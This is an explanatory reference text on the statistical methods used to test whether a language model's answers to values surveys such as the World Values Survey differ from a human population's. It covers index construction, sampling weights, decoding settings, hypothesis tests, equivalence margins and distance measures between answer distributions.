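# Testing whether an AI model's values differ from those of a human population

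## Value indices, surveys and language models as respondents

Social scientists find out what people value mostly by asking them. An interviewer reads out questions such as "How important is God in your life?" or "Can abortion ever be justified?", and the respondent picks each answer from a card. A researcher then combines the answers to several questions into a single score, called a *value index*. A *population profile* is the distribution of answers or scores in a defined group of people, estimated from a sample. The best-known source of such profiles is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered more than 120 societies.

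In the early 2020s researchers began to put the same questions to language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece; a chat assistant uses those probabilities to compose its replies one piece at a time. Such a program will usually answer a survey question, so a researcher can compute its index and measure how far it lies from that of Sweden or Jordan. The statistical problem, which concerns only stated answers, is to decide when that distance is evidence of a difference in values. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that people's answers to these surveys correlate with some of their real-world behaviour, and that researchers cannot assume the same of a model.

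### From answers to an index

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places societies along two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin. The map uses ten items, each of which counts mainly towards one axis.

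| Item | What the respondent does | Main axis |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | rates from 1 to 10 | traditional / secular |
| Justifiability of abortion | rates from 1 to 10 | traditional / secular |
| National pride | picks one of four grades | traditional / secular |
| Respect for authority | calls more of it good, bad, or doesn't mind | traditional / secular |
| Autonomy index | picks qualities that children should learn | traditional / secular |
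| Happiness | picks one of four grades | survival / self-expression |
| Trust in people | chooses between trust and caution | survival / self-expression |
| Petition signing | has done it, might do it, never would | survival / self-expression |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | rates from 1 to 10 | survival / self-expression |
| Post-materialist index | picks two of four national goals | survival / self-expression |

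The answers come on different scales, so the first step is to standardise them: subtract the item's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten items that captures as much as possible of the variation between respondents, and a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. A "varimax" rotation turns the two axes until each item counts mostly towards one of them. Tao and colleagues did this with 393,536 individual responses from 112 countries (five of which dropped out because an item was missing) and rescaled the two component scores with the survey association's published constants:

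$$x = 1.81\,PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\,PC_2 - 0.01$$

A country's position is the average of its respondents' rescaled scores. Tao and colleagues added the models only after these calculations. They standardised each model's ten answers with the human means and standard deviations, then applied the human weights to get the model's position.

The two components explain 39% of the variation between individuals, so the map leaves out most of the differences between people's answers to the ten questions. Two dimensions capture more of the variation between country averages. *Exploring the Unknown* reports that Inglehart's 1997 analysis found two dimensions that accounted for over half of the cross-national variance in a larger set of items, and that they reappeared when researchers repeated the analysis on later surveys with 23 more countries.

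Maps with this name are not all built the same way, though. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) ran the component analysis on the average answers of 88 countries instead of on individuals' answers, then used the same two rescaling formulas. Country averages vary less than individuals' answers do. In an invented example, an item has a mean of 4, with a standard deviation of 3 across people and 2 across country averages. A model that answers 10 is then two standard deviations from the mean if the analysis uses individuals and three if it uses country averages. Coordinates from the two papers are therefore not strictly interchangeable, even for the same model.

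Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire works differently. It describes a person in a sentence or two (someone who wants to be rich, someone who likes surprises) and asks the respondent "how much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale. Averaging the portraits that belong to one value, such as security or benevolence, gives a raw score. Some people call nearly every portrait similar to themselves and others hardly any, so Schwartz's scoring subtracts each respondent's own mean over all the portraits:

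$$c_{iv} = \bar{x}_{iv} - \bar{x}_{i}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{iv}$ is person $i$'s average rating for value $v$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the person's average over all ratings. Someone who rates benevolence 5 and power 3 around a mean of 4 gets +1 and −1, as does someone who rates them 6 and 4 around a mean of 5. The corrected index therefore measures a person's priorities among values rather than how highly they rate values overall. If a respondent's score rises on one value, it must fall on another. The correction also removes a model's tendency to agree with everything. Instead of using averages, *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, a study based on Schwartz's theory, ranked the values in each country by the percentage of people who most preferred them.

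Geert Hofstede's country scores have a third construction. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, describe the current questionnaire: 24 questions and six dimensions, each with a fixed formula over four of the questions. In the 2013 edition, "power distance" (how far people accept unequal power) is

$$PDI = 35(m_{07} - m_{02}) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

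where $m_{07}$ is a group's mean answer to question 7, and so on, and $C$ is a constant that the researcher may choose to bring the scores into a convenient range. Two things follow. The score belongs to a group, so no single person has one. And because the zero point is arbitrary, only differences between groups questioned in the same way carry meaning, which makes it awkward to set a model's score beside a published country table. The original data came from 116,000 employees of IBM in 40 countries, and *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, an analysis of World Values Survey data, recounts the standing criticism that a questionnaire written to study one company's staff may not measure the values of nations.

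### How a survey reaches a population

The target population for wave 7 of the World Values Survey (2017 to 2022) was every adult who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. National teams drew probability samples, in which each person has a known chance of selection. They often sampled in stages, choosing districts, then households, then one person in each household. Most interviews were face to face, but the United States used web and telephone interviews between late April and the end of May 2017.

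The organisers required an *effective* sample size of 1,200 for countries with more than two million inhabitants, 1,000 for smaller ones and 1,500 for very large and diverse ones. A sample's effective size is the number of people in a simple random sample that would give the same precision. The American team had proposed a sample of 2,500 adults, and its data file contains 2,596. The Czech file contains 1,200, in sampling units numbered from 1 to 120, or about ten people per unit if every number is in use. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so ten interviews in one place usually give less information than ten scattered across the country. With 1,200 people, the Czech sample reaches the required effective size only if its design lost no precision.

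Weights repair unequal chances of selection. If the interviewer picks one adult per household, someone who lives with three other adults has a quarter of the chance of someone who lives alone, and the analyst counts that person's answer four times as heavily. Further adjustments bring the sample's mix of age, sex or education into line with the country's. The weighted mean of an index is

$$\bar{x}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

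and weighted shares work the same way. (Weights also affect the error of the estimate, a matter for the calculation of uncertainty.) A researcher who compares a model with the raw, unweighted file is comparing it with whoever happened to be interviewed.

### How a model answers a question

The text given to a model is the *prompt*. Chat models usually take it in two parts, a system prompt that sets the situation and a user prompt that makes the request. Tao and colleagues used the system prompt "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". Their user prompt contained the question, the answer scale and an instruction to give only a score. They revised the formatting instructions for each question until the models reliably answered with only a score or an option.

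For a fixed prompt, the model gives each possible answer with some probability, and these probabilities make up its *response distribution*. What the researcher sees depends on how the software picks from it, a step known as decoding. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable next piece of text. *Sampling* draws at random according to the probabilities, so that each *run* (one answer, or one completed questionnaire) may differ from the last. A setting called temperature, $T$, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, write it as

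$$\tilde{p}_k \propto p_k^{1/T}$$

where $p_k$ is the original probability of answer $k$. Take the question about respect for authority, with the answers coded 1 (good), 2 (don't mind) and 3 (bad), and an imaginary model that gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Temperature | Good | Don't mind | Bad | Mean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.24 |
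| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.72 |

Temperature changes the average answer as well as the spread. Abels and colleagues note that a high temperature pulls the expected answer towards the middle of the scale, and a low one pulls it towards the most likely option. To correct for this, they multiply each $p_k^{1/T}$ by $\exp(\beta r_k)$, where $r_k$ is the answer's numerical code, and choose $\beta$ so that the mean stays the same.

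So a model's measured position depends partly on the decoding settings. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and, because the answers were then close to deterministic, asked each version of a prompt only once. Nguyen and Ahmad also used temperature 0 for the models they ran themselves, but left the commercial models, including GPT-4o, at their providers' default settings. Their table therefore combines positions obtained under different decoding settings.

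There is also a choice about what to read. Some researchers read the written answer and extract the number. Others read the probabilities directly: Abels and colleagues take the model's log-probabilities over the admissible answers, which yields the response distribution from a single query with no *sampling noise*, the variation that comes from drawing only a finite number of runs. Arora and colleagues worked with older models that fill in blanks. They turned a question about time for personal or home life into a sentence with the last word missing and computed

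$$\log P(\text{important}) - \log P(\text{unimportant})$$

The result does not map naturally onto the survey's scale. The comparison with the human scores used rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Reading answer probabilities directly from the model can also mislead. Some models process "10" as a "1" followed by a "0", so the probability of "1" as the first symbol combines the two ends of a ten-point scale. And if a researcher keeps only the admissible answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, the resulting distribution hides cases where the model would most probably have refused to answer.

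A model needs an answer to all ten items to be placed on the map. Llama3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts that Nguyen and Ahmad tried, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused the one on national pride, so neither has a position on their map. They did calculate a position for AceGPT-7B by setting its missing answer to the middle of the scale, but they do not endorse the result because that answer is invented. Tao and colleagues have no position for Libya from GPT-3.5-turbo because it declined the homosexuality question in all ten wordings of the Libyan prompt. However, they also report only 2 refusals on that question in 1,070 queries, so one of the two statements must be wrong. Human respondents skip questions too, but a model's refusals fall on the most contested items, which account for much of the separation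 between countries, so dropping the affected cases is far from harmless.

### A default model and an assigned persona

Giving a model a survey can mean two different tasks. The researcher can assign no identity and record the model's default answers, or tell the model to play a member of a population, such as an average person born and living in Thailand or an 85-year-old Danish woman. Abels and colleagues take the second task furthest. They draw real respondents from a country's survey data, turn each one's answers into a verbal description, prompt the model once per description and average the resulting probabilities.

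When a model is told to answer as someone from a particular country, its distance from that country's survey results is a prediction error, but when it answers by default, the distance only describes the model, because there is no country it ought to match. The two measurements can also rank countries in opposite orders, as Tao and colleagues found with GPT-4o. By default, it was 4.10 map units from Jordan and 0.20 from Finland. It was 0.36 from Jordan when told to answer as a Jordanian, and 2.43 from Finland when told to answer as a Finn. A researcher who had only the persona results would conclude that the model is close to Jordan and far from Finland, the reverse of its default position.

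The comparison of values in this reference is mainly the first task, though few studies perform it cleanly. The prompt "You are an average human being" already gives the model an identity, if a thin one, and could lead it to guess how the average human would answer. Nguyen and Ahmad kept a similar line in all their prompts. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, didn't tell the model who it is. They asked it to imagine surveying a number of random people on a topic, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, and had a second model label each imagined reply as for or against. They describe the result as the model's default alignment, but they asked the model to predict other people's opinions, which it could do correctly whatever it would answer for itself. Removing every hint of identity causes a different problem, because some survey items presuppose one. The national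 pride question, as reproduced in *World Value Survey Data*, reads "How proud are you to be FRENCH?", with an instruction to substitute the respondent's own nationality, which a default model doesn't have.

### Four statistical terms

A *null hypothesis* is the claim of no difference that a researcher tests, for instance that a model's mean index equals the population's. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from it as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The *standard error* is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary between samples of the same size. If a researcher drew many samples and calculated a 95% *confidence interval* from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

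In the American survey, 2,475 respondents have a score on a longer, 12-item version of the post-materialist index, which runs from 0 to 5, and 121 have no score. The mean is 2.31 and the standard deviation is 1.36. If we treat the scored respondents, for simplicity, as an unweighted simple random sample, the standard error is $1.36/\sqrt{2475} \approx 0.027$ and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.25 to 2.36. If a model averaged 2.40 over many sampled runs, with a standard error of 0.04, the gap would be about 1.95 times the combined standard error $\sqrt{0.027^2 + 0.04^2}$, and the p-value would be near 0.05.

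If the researcher decodes greedily instead, every run returns the same whole number, say 2. The standard error over runs is then zero, the model's score is 11 standard errors of the American mean below that mean, and the p-value is tiny. But a quarter of the Americans with a score also scored 2.

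## What "the model differs from the population" can mean

The two results for that greedy model are compatible because they concern different hypotheses, one about the American mean and one about individual Americans. "The model differs from the population" can also be a claim about the full distribution of answers, or about how answers go together (whether, say, people who rate God as important also tend to reject abortion). Each of these four claims needs its own test, since a model can differ from the population in some of these ways and not others.

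Suppose an index has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in some population, a simple random sample of 1,500 people gives the same mean and standard deviation, and a model scores 1.2.

### Equal means

The null hypothesis here is that the model's mean index equals the population's. If the model's score is exact, because the researcher decoded greedily or calculated an average from the answer probabilities, then only the human mean has sampling error, and a one-sample t-test applies:

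$$t = \frac{m - \bar{x}}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.2 - 0}{1/\sqrt{1500}} \approx 46.5$$

Here $m$ is the model's score, and $\bar{x}$, $s$ and $n$ are the mean, standard deviation and size of the human sample. A gap of 46 standard errors shows beyond doubt that the model's score differs from the population mean. Even if clustering and weighting had doubled the variance of the survey mean, $t$ would still be 33.

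When the model's score is an average over $r$ sampled runs, it has an error of its own, and Welch's t-test includes both:

$$t = \frac{\bar{m} - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{s_m^2/r + s^2/n}}$$

Student's t-test, the older two-sample test, pools the two groups' variances into one. This works when both groups vary equally, but a model's runs often vary much less than people do. With 15,000 runs whose standard deviation is 0.1, pooling gives a standard error of 0.0086, while Welch's formula gives 0.0258, so the pooled test's t statistic is three times as large as it should be.

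A researcher with several indices could run a t-test on each, but ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Hotelling's $T^2$ tests all the means together:

$$T^2 = n\,(\mathbf{m} - \bar{\mathbf{x}})^{\top} S^{-1} (\mathbf{m} - \bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

Each bold letter is a list of scores, one per index, and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the human scores, which records how much each index varies and how the indices vary together. With a single index, $T^2$ equals $t^2$.

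Whichever formula they use, these tests will reject the hypothesis that a model's mean equals Sweden's for practically any model if the survey is large enough, because nobody expects the two means to be exactly equal. The size of $t$ depends on the sample size as much as on the model. The same score of 1.2 would be 4.6 standard errors from the mean of a 15-person sample and 465 from the mean of a sample of 150,000.

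### An unusual individual

Clinicians have a similar problem when they compare one patient with a group of healthy controls, and Crawford and Howell proposed a test for it in 1998. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains that their test is more conservative than the one-sample t-test because it gives the patient's score the same variance as a control's, whereas the one-sample test treats the patient's score as a constant.

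Applied to a model, the null hypothesis is that its score is one more draw from the human population. The gap between one person and a sample mean has two sources of variance: $\sigma^2$ from the person and $\sigma^2/n$ from the mean. Adding them gives $\sigma^2(n+1)/n$, hence

$$t = \frac{m - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}} = \frac{1.2}{\sqrt{1501/1500}} \approx 1.20$$

on $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value is about 0.23. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the model stands near the 88th percentile, so roughly one person in eight scores higher. It is 46 standard errors from the mean and it is also an unremarkable individual, and both statements are true.

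The correction under the root matters mainly when the human group is small. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data*, a genetics paper that uses the same formula, works through a case with ten controls, a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a single score of 0.4. The result is a $t$ of about 0.95 in size and a probability of 0.365. (The paper labels this one-tailed, but it is the two-tailed value. The one-tailed value is half as large.)

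With 1,500 respondents, a researcher can also count the people who score higher than the model instead of using the formula. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, ranked models against a human comparison group on a detective game and found that they rose from the lowest quarter to roughly the top 5% over nine months of 2025. The game tested reasoning, so higher scores were better. On a value index, a very low score is as unusual as a very high one, so the statistical test should be two-sided.

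Passing the single-case test is weak evidence of anything, especially on a short scale. Take the American post-materialist index again, which runs from 0 to 5. The greedy model's score of 2 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.82. But a model that scored 0, the lowest possible value, would have a p-value of 0.09, and one that scored 5 would just get under 0.05. Only a model at the very top of the scale could count as unusual. (The t-distribution is also a rough fit for an index with so few values, which is another reason to count people.)

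Several indices together make the test more demanding, because a combination can be rare when each score is common. The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how far a point lies from the centre of the human scores once their spread and correlations are taken into account:

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{m} - \bar{\mathbf{x}})^{\top} S^{-1} (\mathbf{m} - \bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

This is Hotelling's expression without the factor $n$. In the invented case $D^2$ is 1.44, and multiplying by $n = 1{,}500$ gives 2,160, the square of 46.5. If we add a second index, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that correlates at 0.5 with the first, and the two are jointly normal, then 38% of people are at least as far from the centre as a model that scores 1.2 on both. For a model that scores 1.2 on one and −1.2 on the other, the figure is under 6%, because people who are high on one index are seldom that low on the other.

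### Equal answer distributions

A model's mean answer could match the population's even if its answers are distributed very differently. If half the people rate something 1 and half rate it 10, a model that always answers 5 or 6 is close to the mean but far from every person's answer. Under the hypothesis of equal distributions, the model gives each answer as often as the population does.

For a single question with a few options, the usual tool is the chi-square test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The standard version assumes a simple random sample. Clustering and weighting make survey counts vary more than the test allows for, so the statistic is too large. Rao and Scott's correction, in its simplest form, divides it by the average *design effect*, the factor by which clustering or weighting raises the variance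 of an estimate above that of a simple random sample. For example, a chi-square of 8.0 on three degrees of freedom is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046), but if the average design effect is 2, the corrected statistic is 4.0, which is not significant (p = 0.26).

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can be used to compare index scores. At each score, it compares the share of model runs at or below that score with the share of people at or below it, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The standard p-values assume continuous scores, so a *permutation test* is safer when many answers are tied, as on a four-point item. The analyst shuffles the labels "model" and "person" many times, recalculates the gap each time, and checks how often it is at least as large as the observed gap.

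Energy-distance and kernel two-sample tests can handle several indices at once. The energy test compares the average distance between a run and a person with the average distances between two runs and between two people. Kernel tests do much the same with similarity instead of distance. P-values for both usually come from permutation.

Here are four imaginary models set against the same normal population. The single-case test uses each model's average score.

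| Model's runs | Gap between means | Single-case p | Largest cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| all at 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| all at 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| half at −2, half at 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| spread exactly as people are | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A model that always gives a population's average answer matches the mean but shows none of the variation in people's answers. Something close to this happens in practice. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) compared how 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B rated a person's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". The model rated each of 60 sentences 20 times in each of four scale layouts, at temperature 1. For the "only" sentences, people averaged 4.31 on a five-point scale, while the model answered 5 every time. On a subset of the items, varying the temperature from 0 to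 2 hardly changed the answers. The study tested only one model, on judgements about sentences rather than values, but *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar finding from earlier research on World Values Survey items, where models' answers showed low variance and a bias that changed from topic to topic.

### Answers that go together

Suppose two yes-or-no questions each split a population in half, and that everyone who says yes to one says yes to the other. A model that answers each question by tossing a fair coin matches both distributions perfectly, yet half its runs give a combination of answers that no person gives. An index assumes that its items go together, so this failure affects what the score means. (Whether models' answers do hang together as people's do is a question about measurement, with its own body of results.)

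The test compares the correlation matrix of the human answers with that of the AI model's answers, or checks whether a factor model that fits the human answers also fits the AI model's. Both methods require the AI model's answers to vary between runs, because correlations can't be computed if its answers are identical every time.

The correlations between a model's answers also depend on how the researcher sends the questions, not only on the model's values, and this choice can determine the result in advance. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes three options: presenting all the items in one prompt, sending one scale at a time, or giving every item its own call. With separate calls and one fixed prompt, no answer can influence another, so the correlations between items across runs are zero apart from chance. When the model gets all the items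 together, its later answers can depend on its earlier ones, so some correlation can appear.

Correlations are also harder to estimate than means. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scores a model's match with a population's centre separately from its match with the population's structure, and repeats each full set of answers three times. Relative to the differences between model conditions, structure varied more from run to run than any other component. The structure score is $\max(0, \rho)$, where $\rho$ is a correlation, so a small shift in $\rho$ around zero can move the overall score between zero and a positive value. Three repeats also leave only two degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96.

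### Whether a run is a respondent

Comparing distributions or correlations requires a sample of model answers. In a survey, each data point represents a person. Researchers disagree about whether to treat each run of a model as a separate respondent or as a repeated measurement of the same system.

A model learns from text by many writers, so each of its runs might be treated as a separate respondent. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of an agent likely to have written the text so far. A prompt that gives no identity is compatible with many writers, so each run may continue the text as a different one. A thousand runs would then be something like a thousand interviews. Treating runs as interviews goes beyond Andreas's claim, which is about what a model can represent.

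Research on "silicon samples", sets of simulated respondents, relies on a more practical version of the assumption. The researcher writes many respondent profiles, prompts the model with each, and analyses the answers as survey data. For example, *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of shopping decisions, tested 52 profiles on 12 sales promotions, with five runs per combination, and pooled the 3,120 answers into response distributions.

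If each run is a respondent, all four hypotheses can be tested as stated. The spread of the runs would then estimate the diversity of a simulated population, correlations across runs would estimate its structure, and each additional run would add a person to the sample.

The opposing view is that repeated runs are only repeated measurements of one system. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication to analyse a model's individual responses as though they came from independent participants. In his analogy, someone who reads 40 sentences in an experiment supplies 40 observations but is still one participant. He separates the unit of observation (one response) from the unit of analysis (the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion). If a researcher averages 20 runs from each of several models and then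 compares the models, each model contributes one data point. On this view, runs may be averaged, and their spread shows how precise the average is. The single-case test suits this view well because it compares one system with many people. A test of equal distributions makes much less sense, because we wouldn't expect one person, interviewed 1,500 times, to reproduce the distribution of opinions in a country.

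Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) used this second approach in *The Generation Gap*. They asked six models 249 survey questions in eight prompt formats and averaged across the formats to get one set of answers per model. They then compared each set with the average answers of 372 human groups (six age groups in each of 62 countries). With only one set of answers per model, there was no distribution to test, and they didn't claim that a model resembled any age group. They tested whether the distance between a model's answers and people's tended to rise with people's age, by fitting a line to the ranks of the six distances. This is a legitimate question, but it differs from the four above, because a model can be closest to the young and still far from everybody. The test also uses very little data. Six groups can fall in 720 orders, and two of those are perfectly sorted by age, so a perfect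 order arises by chance 0.3% of the time. Yet the paper's t-test gives such cases a p-value of 0.000.

Evidence can help decide between the two views. If runs are respondents, repeated runs should disagree roughly as much as people do. Brousse and Radpour's results count against this, and they conclude that variation across runs is "noise around a single fixed judgment". *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that runs simulating computer-security experts agreed with one another more than they agreed with the human experts. Models also fail to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", in which the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most of the individual guesses because their errors partly cancel. Lin's review of psychological research on models, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), attributes this failure to a lack of statistically independent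 errors.

None of this is quite decisive for simulated respondents with profiles, because two people with the same age, sex and politics may also agree with each other more than either agrees with a model. The right comparison is between several model runs under one profile and several real people who share that profile and answer the same items. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) acknowledges that its data don't allow this comparison, because participants with the same profile usually saw different policy proposals.

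Evidence could also count against treating runs as measurements. If half of a model's runs gave devout, traditional answers to all ten items of the cultural map and the other half gave secular answers to all ten, the average would describe none of the runs, as with the model in the table that alternates between −2 and 2. A researcher who found such clusters, and found them again on new questions, would have good reason to describe the model as several respondents. Averaging the runs before looking at them individually would hide the clusters.

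For silicon samples, the amount of information in repeated runs can be calculated. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make a forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, 18,225 forecasts in all, and found that roughly 96% of the variance lay between survey responses and only the remainder between repeated calls. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the design effect of clusters of size $k$ is

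$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(k - 1)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. With $\rho = 0.96$ and $k = 3$ it is 2.92, so the 18,225 forecasts carry about as much information on an overall mean as 6,240 independent ones. Repeating the calls added almost nothing, and the study sensibly used the mean of each three. If the shoppers in *Beyond Averages* were equally consistent, the 260 answers to each promotion would be worth about 54. For this kind of study, then, the unit is much closer to the profile than to the run.

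For a default model with one fixed prompt, part of the dispute is resolved once the researcher states what the runs are meant to represent. Lin's review allows that runs in fresh contexts, with the same prompt and settings, may be independent draws from the model's response distribution, but they are not independent in the way that different people are. A thousand runs are therefore a good sample of the model's responses to that prompt, but not a sample of a population. This matters because a researcher can cheaply add runs to increase the test statistic. Say the model averages 0.1 on the invented index, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs. A Welch test on 100 runs gives $t = 2.5$, and 10,000 runs give 3.8, close to the limit of 3.9 set by the human survey's error. The extra runs give no information about whether a gap of 0.1 would persist under a different prompt.

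For that reason, *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* proposes validating a narrower unit, the combination of a model checkpoint (one saved version of the model), a prompt and its settings. The version matters because a deployed model's behaviour can change between versions without announcement, as *Probable but Not Valid* notes.

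*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses yet another unit of analysis, the scenario. It measures 20 models on the two axes of the cultural map with short scenarios that each offer two defensible choices. Repeated answers to one scenario are not independent, so analysts of such tests average them first and then calculate the standard error over the scenario averages. This works for a benchmark whose scenarios represent a larger set of possible scenarios. It transfers poorly to the standard ten-item map, because those ten items define the index. A standard error over items would describe how much the result might vary if the questions were different, but different questions would make a different index.

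For the default comparison, the evidence supports treating runs as measurements. To overturn that, answers would have to vary across runs much as they vary across people, and correlate within a run much as they do within a person.

### When a non-significant result is not a match

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a model matches a population, though researchers sometimes read it that way. Suppose a model scores 0.25 on the invented index and the researcher has surveyed only 50 people. The standard error of the human mean is 0.14, $t$ is 1.8 and the p-value is about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.03 to 0.53, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a difference of half a standard deviation. With 1,500 people, the same gap would be almost ten standard errors. Counting a non-significant result as a match would therefore make a model more likely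 to pass when fewer people are surveyed.

The single-case test has the same limit. A model at 0 passes it, and so does one at 1.9.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is now that the true gap $\Delta$ is at least that large, in one direction or the other, and the "two one-sided tests" procedure takes the directions separately:

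$$H_{01}: \Delta \le -\delta \qquad\qquad H_{02}: \Delta \ge \delta$$

The researcher may claim equivalence only after rejecting both null hypotheses, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies wholly between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail. A small, noisy study will usually fail, as it should, because its interval is wide.

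With a margin of 0.3, the survey of 50 people doesn't establish equivalence for the model with a gap of 0.25, because its interval reaches 0.49. The survey of 1,500 does, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.29. That interval also excludes zero, so the model differs from the population mean, but by less than the researcher had decided would matter. The 50-person survey shows neither a difference nor equivalence, and should be reported as having too little data to tell.

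Researchers can compare whole distributions in the same way, by setting a margin on the distance between them instead of on the gap between means. In both cases, the conclusion depends on the margin. One defensible choice is a *human-to-human baseline*, such as the usual gap between two regions of the same country. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the model's score, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to count any model as equivalent to any population.

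## Distance measures between answer distributions

A margin on whole distributions requires a *distance measure*, a number for how different two distributions are, and researchers have no standard one. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that put standard questionnaires to language models. Sixteen name the measure they use to compare models with people. Together, these sixteen use eight different measures, counting the normalised and plain versions of a measure as one. Simple accuracy is the most common, with five studies. Only four use the Wasserstein, Kullback-Leibler or Jensen-Shannon measures, which compare full distributions.

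The choice of distance measure can reverse a ranking of models. Here are the answers of a human population and three invented models to one question with four ordered options.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| Model C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.55 |

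A's mean answer is the closest to the human mean, with a gap of 0.05, compared with 0.50 for B and 0.60 for C. But A gives the same answer every time, and 65% of people give a different one.

### Definitions

*Mean squared difference* compares only averages. Libovický rescales every question to run from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's score and the human average, and averages the squares over all $J$ questions:

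$$\text{MSD} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} (\bar{y}_j - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

Here $\bar{y}_j$ is the model's mean on question $j$ and $\bar{x}_j$ is the human mean. For the single question above, the result is 0.0003 for A, 0.028 for B and 0.040 for C. The researcher has to average a model's runs before squaring. Squaring each run's gap first adds the variance of the runs to the result, so a model that answered exactly as people do would score 0.105, far worse than A's 0.0003.

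*Total variation* is half the sum of the differences between the shares. With $p_i$ for the share of people who choose answer $i$ and $q_i$ for the model's share, it is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This gives 0.65 for A and 0.20 for both B and C, so A, which had the best mean, is now the farthest away. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) equivalently defines this distance as the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

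*Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) compares the shares as ratios:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) describes it as the rate at which evidence builds up against $q$ when the answers really come from $p$. The divergence from humans to A is infinite because its first term is $0.40 \ln(0.40/0)$. This follows from the interpretation, since a single person who answers 1 proves that the answers did not all come from A. The divergence from A to humans is only $\ln(1/0.35) \approx 1.05$. For any model that always gives one answer, the KL divergence from model to humans is minus the logarithm of the share of people who give that answer, so it does not depend on how the other people answered.

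A common fix for an infinite divergence is to add a small probability to each empty category. The result then depends mainly on the probability chosen. If each of A's three missing answers is given a probability of 0.01, the divergence from humans to A is 1.76. With 0.001 it is 3.24, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 1.5.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JS) avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, $a = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$, which is empty only where both are:

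$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p\,\|\,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q\,\|\,a)$$

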